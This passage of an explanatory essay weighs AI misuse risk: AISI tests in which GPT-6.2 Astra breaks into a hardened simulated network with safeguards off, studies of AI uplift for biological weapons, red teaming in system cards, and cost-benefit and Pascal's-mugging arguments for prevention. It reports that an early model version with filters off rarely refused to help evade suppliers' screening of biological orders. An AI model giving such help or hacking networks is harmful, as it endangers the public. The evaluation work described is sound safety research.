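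Past intrusions may also cause more damage later. An attacker who gained access to a system in October can wait until spring to use that access, so a low damage total in December is only partly reassuring.

Encouragingly, ordinary security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find and exploit weaknesses that organizations had previously tolerated. The people who blame human failings are therefore partly right. An organization that has put off repairs for ten years can greatly reduce its risk by making them, whatever happens to AI.

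### What the strongest models can do

The attacks of autumn 2026 are a poor guide to the limits of AI because many of the attackers used cheap models. AISI tests the strongest models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had strong security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

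| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, with no human help. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

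The model may sometimes fail, even though it succeeded in all twelve attempts. A model with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 7% chance of doing the same. Occasional failures would hardly matter to an attacker, because ten attempts at $168 each cost less than hiring Bowley's expert once.

The conditions of the test matter much more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack: OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9 rightly concludes that the result does not mean anyone can use the public version to break into a real company's network.

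The absence of defenders may be the most important of these conditions. The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and found it much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the two models almost identical scores for evasion, 52% and 51%. If models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, a real security team would stop some of the attacks that succeeded in AISI's undefended network.

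The safeguards offer less lasting protection, because they work only while a company controls access to the model, and open-weight models are catching up. In tests during 2025, the AI Security Institute found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks, and by 2026 the gap had narrowed. The institute cautions that these results don't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances as quickly. Still, it would be rash to assume that only people with OpenAI's permission will ever have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

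OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety policy, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. One way to reach this level, according to OpenAI, is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. Irregular's results for the older Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, are less alarming. It concluded that this model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. These findings may understate what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

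AISI did not compare the models with human attackers using ordinary tools, so it measured capability rather than uplift. But few people could break into a well-defended network in 15 hours, and hardly any would do it for $168, so an unrestricted version would probably give most potential attackers a large uplift.

### Damage on the scale of a catastrophe

Nobody has observed an AI-assisted cyberattack that killed large numbers of people or brought down a country's essential services. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because AI-assisted attacks have been common for only a few months. If they had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, there would still be about a 99% chance of no catastrophe in the first three months. This short record doesn't support the 5% figure either.

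The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The FBI says such attacks have already begun elsewhere. But "attack" includes failed attempts, and even a successful attack on one water company would be far from a catastrophe.

To become a catastrophe, a cyberattack would have to disable many essential services at once and keep them down for longer than people could manage without them. A thousand unrelated attacks on small firms would not do that, however much money they cost. A flaw in software that hospitals, power companies and banks all use is more worrying, because an attacker who exploited it before it was repaired could reach many of those services in the same week. Whitehouse expects AI to expose large numbers of long-hidden flaws in quick succession, and has urged organizations to prepare for a "patch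 wave", a rush of urgent repairs.

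## How much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons

People who worry about misuse cite biological weapons more often than any other route to mass death, mainly because an infectious disease can start with a few people and spread by itself. A cyberattack, by contrast, has to disable many services at once to cause a catastrophe. Even RAND's researchers, who doubted that AI could kill everyone, could not rule out disease as a way of doing it. But somebody would have to make the weapon, and people disagree about whether AI removes the obstacle to making it.

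### Information or skill

Some people think the main obstacle is information. A would-be attacker has to find the relevant science, understand it and work out the cause of each failure. That used to take years of study or a willing expert, and a chatbot can now do much of the expert's job.

Others think the obstacle is practical. An attacker needs materials, equipment and *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain from laboratory work and find hard to put into words. On this view, the information has been in libraries and online for years, and a chatbot that explains it more clearly doesn't improve anyone's laboratory skills.

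To defend the second view, sceptics have to show both that laboratory work is hard and that the information was easy to get and use before AI. In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance of working out what to do, a 5% chance of then doing it properly, and a 20% chance of obtaining everything needed. The chance of succeeding at all three is one in 1,000. If AI raises the first figure to 90% and the others stay the same, the chance becomes nine in 1,000, so AI has made success nine times as likely without improving the attacker's laboratory skills. But if the attacker already had a 90% chance of working out what to do from information online, even perfect advice would only raise the chance of success from nine to ten in 1,000.

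Some biologists also doubt that the practical obstacle is very high. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, an organization that works on biological security. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so it is unwise to count on attackers' inexperience. But people with that much experience may have forgotten how hard the basics are for a beginner, so trials with actual beginners are better evidence.

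### The first studies

The best-known early demonstration concerned chemical weapons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues altered an AI system for discovering medicines so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It generated 40,000 in six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* still cited this result as a warning in September 2026. The molecules existed only as designs on a computer, and anyone who wanted to use one would still have had to make it. The experiment also did not measure uplift (what AI adds to a person's other tools), since chemists already knew of many poisons.

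In 2023 Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the students got general guidance within an hour. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine.

Researchers soon added comparison groups. In early 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had teams plan biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let some people in each group use a version of GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that such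 studies found limited evidence of substantial help beyond what the internet offered.

These studies are now mostly of historical interest because the models of December 2026 are several generations ahead of GPT-4. RAND's teams also used public chatbots that sometimes refused to answer.

### What written tests measure

AI has since become much better at answering questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties got 22.1% right. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in early 2025, got 43.8%. It outperformed 94% of the virologists, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the researchers who later tested AI in a laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports a score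 of 58%.

Models can also help beginners with this kind of work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biological security. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where the two groups could be compared. The study appeared in February 2026, so none of the several models it tested is among the strongest today.

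The ratio of 4.16 doesn't measure how good the novices became. Improvements from 5% to 21% and from 20% to 83% would both be roughly fourfold, but only the second would make a novice reliable. The models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so the novices were not making full use of them. More practice might increase the uplift even if the models stayed the same.

High scores on written questions can mislead for a more basic reason, which is that experts write the questions and know which details matter. A beginner at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the chatbot's answer makes sense. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* acknowledges that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which existing tests may miss. The *Beam Model Technical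 Report* (2026), on another recent model, also states that the virology test does not measure success in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's work there.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested something closer to everyday judgement by giving AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria for a good decision, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test is small, each agent attempted each task once, and the criteria come from one laboratory's decisions. Still, the results suggest that a model can have a lot of biological knowledge but give poor guidance to someone who can't tell which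 part of it applies.

### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence about hands-on work comes from Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions and nobody to ask. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

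The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 was available for only about the last two weeks.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Almost nobody did, and AI made no significant difference. The result surprised the researchers, as well as the experts and superforecasters who had predicted it:

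| Share completing the central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a larger share of people reach the step at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (slightly less likely than without AI) to 2.62 times.

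Participants seem to have found AI less useful than they had hoped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive than those who used it less.

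This is the best evidence available to those who think skill is the real barrier. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not have a very large effect. If AI had made success five times as likely, about a third of the AI group should have finished, but only four people did.

The trial is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Only nine people completed the central tasks, five without AI and four with it, so two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, which is a short time to learn laboratory work, and a patient attacker could take years.

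In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do each task separately. Finishing every task would not have shown that a participant could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project alone.

### Whether newer models would do better

The models in the trial are well out of date. Anthropic alone has released several more capable ones, most recently the two described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

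The next best evidence is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND. They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why people had failed at one of the central tasks. Before starting the hands-on part, participants had to make some choices that they could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made lack of practical skill look like the main problem.

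The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. If we count only the 29 who made choices that could have worked, the success rate at the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Models had often given incorrect advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the worst mistakes.

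This suggests that better models could produce more uplift, but 41% is probably too high an estimate of how many people would succeed if given the right answer. Those who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been more careful or able, and others given the right answer might still have failed in the lab. Only a new trial could show how many of them would have succeeded.

Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Users with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. There are far fewer such people, but each starts much closer to being able to do harm. No laboratory trials with trained biologists appear to have been published.

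### What the companies report

AI companies publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. Anthropic's system cards distinguish two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

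Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the lower threshold, but treats the model as if it does and applies matching protections. With these in place, the company considers the risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible". It concludes that the model does not cross the higher threshold.

The judgement about the higher threshold rests partly on *red teaming*, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. Biologists rated the help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found that it gave optimistic plans, made large numerical errors and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. This fits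 the idea that trained people gain more from AI than beginners do.

A separate exercise gave a more worrying result. Anthropic asked five biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI specialist, to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease in 16 hours. Two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the other three. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. The exercise was small, concerned defence and was done on paper, but it suggests that AI can replace some specialist knowledge for people who are already scientists.

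Mythos 5.2 followed in November and brought modest gains. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on a similar exercise, whose graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability, below its top level of "Critical", as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. An outside evaluation, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), describes the model as highly capable but finds no "distinct step change in biological capabilities" over earlier ones. The testers also found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused to help evade the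 checks that suppliers make on biological orders, though the version with all its safeguards on always refused. OpenAI then provided a version that refused every such request.

### Whether the companies measure real risk

Critics suspect that these assessments overstate the danger in some ways and understate it in others. Some of the tests probably exaggerate it, because they reward a design that looks right to an automated grader. Anthropic plans to drop one test for this reason, saying that its results may not be "meaningful proxies" for whether a design would work in a living organism. Hong and colleagues conclude from their trial that AI may help less in a laboratory than its strong results on knowledge tests suggest. MIT Technology Review notes that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions against biological weapons sufficient.

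Other critics worry that the companies will miss a real danger. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross Anthropic's higher threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Red teaming also depends on the opinions of a few people, so choosing different reviewers could change the conclusion. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a score of 0.

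Newer tests address some of these weaknesses. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI asked its model to predict the results of 21 real experiments that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have memorized the answers. In another, the model had to carry out simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. Both tests are better than a quiz, but neither measures what a person could do with the model's help.

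The companies also have an interest in the outcome, since a finding of high risk could delay a product. That is a good reason to want outside testers like SecureBio. But a company that wanted to hide the danger would be unlikely to treat its own models as having crossed the lower threshold.

### Whether anyone has tried

AI does not appear to have contributed substantially to any publicly known biological attack. This is only slightly reassuring, because biological attacks were rare before AI, and anyone preparing one would try to keep it secret.

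According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic reported five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic blocked the conversations. Such research often also has peaceful uses, so the cases do not prove that anyone meant harm. Gounder objects that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law would have required another company to do the same. These users were scientists, whereas the only large laboratory trial studied beginners.

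### What would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collected the predictions for Active Site's trial, reports in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It seems sensible that the risk would rise less than the uplift, because an outbreak depends on more than beginners' success in a laboratory. Respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the actual result and each other's forecasts. But they had badly overestimated how many people would finish, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right.

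A more decisive trial would use current models and cover all the work from planning and obtaining materials to a finished product, with harmless substitutes throughout. It would also need more people, or better-prepared ones. If 6.6% of beginners again succeeded without AI and AI doubled that share, researchers would need roughly 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, about four times as many as Active Site had. If they instead recruited people with some laboratory training, and 30% of them succeeded without AI, about 40 per group would be enough to detect a doubling.

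If the group with AI in such a trial did no better than the group without it, people who think information is the main barrier should worry considerably less about the models tested, though they could reasonably ask for another trial when much better models appeared. If the group with AI finished several times as often, people who think practical skill is the barrier could no longer rely on a lack of skill to stop attackers, and would have to show that the difficulty of obtaining real materials or releasing a weapon would.

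## The reply that a modest probability of a very large harm is enough

Nobody knows how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is, and AI-assisted cyberattacks have been common for too short a time to show how bad they could get. People who favour preparing answer that governments can do so without settling these questions first. Households insure against fires that will probably never happen, and preparing for an unlikely disaster can likewise make sense if the disaster would be large enough and the preparation would prevent enough of it.

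### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of some harm in a given year, *L* the size of the harm in money, and *C* the yearly cost of a measure against it. The expected harm is then *p* × *L*. The *avoidable share*, *e*, is the fraction of the expected harm that the measure would remove. The measure is worth its cost when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the *break-even probability*, *C* / (*e* × *L*). Anyone who thinks the harm is more likely than that should favour the measure, even if they don't expect the harm to happen.

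To use the formula for deaths, someone has to put a price on them. Governments already do this when they decide which safety rules are worth having. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*. They estimate it from surveys, from what people spend on things like smoke alarms, and from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

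The numbers in this example are illustrative. A catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, so *L* is $100 trillion. A measure would remove a tenth of the risk.

| Probability per year | Expected harm per year | Most that the measure is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| One in a million | $100 million | $10 million |
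| One in a billion | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The second row may look extravagant, but it comes to very little per person. A 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths, spread over eight billion people, gives each of them a 1.25 in a million chance of dying that year. Removing it entirely would be worth $12.50 each, and removing a tenth would be worth $1.25. (The $10 million is an American figure. Governments of poorer countries use lower ones, which would raise the break-even probability.)

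If the measure costs $1 billion a year, it breaks even at a probability of one in 10,000. At one in a million, it is worth only $10 million, which would not pay for much. The reply therefore works for a modest probability but not for a tiny one, even when the harm is 10 million deaths.

The reply also depends on there being a measure that would reduce the risk. If a measure removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the harm would have to be ten times as likely to justify the same cost. Someone who thinks that nothing would help has no reason to pay for preparation, even if they are certain that disaster is coming.

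### What Jones calculated

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened. Jones argues that this suggests how much people will give up to avoid a risk of that size, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade.

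If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person each year. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could reasonably spend 5% to 10% of their income each year on preventing it. But that assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

Jones therefore built a model in which spending removes only part of the risk and each extra dollar does less than the one before. Its main assumptions are:

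- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, once, in ten years' time;
- no amount of spending could remove more than half of that risk;
- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

In the model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly varied assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, no spending was justified, because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1% and the other assumptions stayed the same, no spending would be justified either.

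These figures come from a March 2025 draft, and the larger ones are hard to reconcile with the draft's assumptions. Under those assumptions, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. Yet the optimal spending in the model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade. The model seems to measure the value of a life in single years of income but the spending in ten-year periods, which would understate the cost about tenfold. With that corrected, the main assumptions would justify no spending unless the risk were two or three times as high or the spending two or three times as effective.

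The published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered. That may still be right if there are cheaper ways to reduce the risk than Jones assumed. The simple calculation about the $100,000 stands, but it gives only the value of removing the whole risk. The share of the risk that spending can remove matters just as much, and Jones had to guess that share.

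### What Shulman and Thornley calculated

Shulman and Thornley use the methods that American agencies use to assess road safety and pollution rules. They consider only disasters from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI that would kill at least five billion people. They propose a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of such a disaster during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

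From there the calculation runs as follows.

1. The disaster would kill at least five out of nine people, so the package lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

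This is well over $400 billion, and Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures for most of the steps, though perhaps not for the 0.1 points. They defend that figure by asking readers to picture a huge number of worlds that are as similar to ours as our evidence allows. They claim that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think one in 200 is closer to the truth, but nobody can test the claim. The package would not be worth its cost if the true figure were below about one in 1,600.

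The costs that Shulman and Thornley list for the package total about $320 billion, including about $300 billion for biological threats and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. So the package could be good value even if the AI part achieved nothing. The AI part alone would have to lower the decade's risk by only about one in 65,000 to pay for itself. A reduction of that size is much easier to believe than one in 1,000, though it is just as hard to check.

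The biological part of the argument doesn't depend on forecasts of anything unprecedented. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. Lowering that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the proposed measures would cost.

The two calculations differ greatly in how much they assume spending can reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to reduce risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Under Jones's main assumptions, the same sum spent in the United States would reduce risk by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. The risks they consider are not exactly the same, but most of the gap comes from different guesses about *e*.

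Neither calculation relies on benefits to people not yet born. Jones assigns those benefits no value, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive in 2025. That share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

This matters because many people associate concern about extinction with *longtermism*, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base their policy on the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. That idea could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, which voters would not accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on protection than governments do now, without asking people to give up much more than the protection is worth to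 them.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics object that this kind of reasoning would let anyone dictate policy by imagining something horrible enough. The formula does seem to allow this, because the break-even probability falls towards zero as *L* grows. A terrible enough harm could therefore justify any expense, even if almost nobody believed it would happen.

The best-known version of the problem is *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill so many people that the number has more digits than the universe has atoms. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But a number that large can be named in a few symbols, so the stranger can easily increase the threat faster than the listener's disbelief grows. Multiplying the tiny probability by the number of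 victims still gives an enormous expected harm.

Yudkowsky presented this as a flaw in the reasoning and would not have paid. He worried that an AI built to maximize expected value would pay, because it would have no common sense to stop it.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the idea into a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who had argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it sensible to believe in God. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to use magic to give Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion and values the wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which makes the deal worth 100 happy days on average, and Pascal gives him the wallet.

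The mugger names the reward after hearing the probability. If Pascal had been a thousand times more sceptical, the mugger would have offered a thousand times more days. This makes Pascal's opinion of the evidence irrelevant, which is a good reason to distrust the argument.

The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley are much harder to abuse in this way, because they count only people who are alive, and there are only about eight billion of them. If each life is valued at $10 million, the death of everyone would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and *L* can't be higher than that. A measure that cost $1 billion a year and removed a tenth of the risk of extinction would break even if that risk were about one in eight million a year. Anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than that can refuse to pay for the measure.

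This limit disappears once someone counts all the people who might ever live. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint from a descendant of Pascal. The stranger needs only plausible facts about how large the future could be and a minuscule chance that an everyday act will affect it, with no appeal to magic.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The obvious defence is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested a threshold of around one in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton puts it much lower, at about one in two quadrillion.

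The wide range suggests that there is no natural threshold. Whether a danger falls below a given threshold also depends on the period considered. A danger with a one in a million chance of happening each year has about a one in 10,000 chance of happening within a century. Someone who used Condorcet's threshold would ignore this danger if they considered each year separately, but take it seriously if they considered the whole century.

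Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that choosing a number is not the only difficulty. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, for a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower again. After 50,000 such trades, you hold a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

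Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory implies that you should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vastly better, as in the devil's last ticket. A *timid* theory implies that you may sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain because its chance of success is very slightly lower. The third feature is denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

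Treating small probabilities as zero is a form of timidity. At some point the devil's offer would lower the probability from just above the threshold to just below it, and that unnoticeable difference would make an immensely valuable ticket worthless.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that this and other problems with timidity are so severe that recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism, is the more plausible view. Another problem is that our choices would depend on distant events that we cannot affect. For example, timidity could follow from an upper limit on how good the world's history can be as a whole. Extra happiness would then count for less the closer history already was to the limit, so you might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding which risks to take today. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this argument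 and a related one, and Wilkinson's later *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian argument against Russell's objections.

Recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite good that is certain. The same reasoning would support Pascal's argument for believing in God, or following whichever preacher promises the greatest reward.

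Even if we ignore tiny probabilities, we may still have to care about extinction. Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring them protects us from the mugger without defeating the case for protecting the far future, according to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give one reason for thinking so. Cycling 35 miles carries roughly a one in a million chance of death, yet it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, which would be ten times the cyclist's risk of death.

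### Whether AI is a case of it

Nobody has solved this paradox, but a government needs a solution before it acts on AI only if the probability of harm is tiny.

Worrying about an AI catastrophe is not a case of Pascal's wager for someone who puts the risk at 1%. People take 1% risks seriously all the time, and few would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Bengio makes a similar reply in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that the argument doesn't need infinite losses, because many finite ones would be unacceptable too. In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Gregory Lewis argues that even people who put a risk at one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 are mistaken when they think, as they sometimes do, that they are falling for Pascal's wager.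 These replies don't settle whether any of the estimates is accurate.

If a reader puts the risk at one in a billion a year, the measure in the worked example is worth $10,000 a year, or about $8 million a year if the catastrophe would kill everyone. The formula therefore supports this reader's view that reducing the risk from AI deserves very little money. If someone then demands billions because trillions of future people might depend on it, the reader has good reason to suspect a Pascal's mugging.

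People also mistake an argument for a Pascal's mugging because they look at one small contribution instead of the whole effort. A $100 donation to safety research has a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe, but so does any single dollar of a large and effective programme. Similarly, it can be rational to have an army even though a single soldier is very unlikely to decide a war. *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities, Not by Large Payoffs* argues that the donation would be a Pascal's wager only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of succeeding.

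### Thorstad's criticism

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examines calculations that count the far future and finds that many of them greatly exaggerate the value of reducing the risk of extinction.

One mistake is to confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in our own time. Bostrom calculated that if Earth can support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million people. But those lives will exist only if humanity survives for another billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, people would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so Bostrom's seemingly small reduction would require making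 the world about 100,000 times safer and keeping it that way for ten million centuries.

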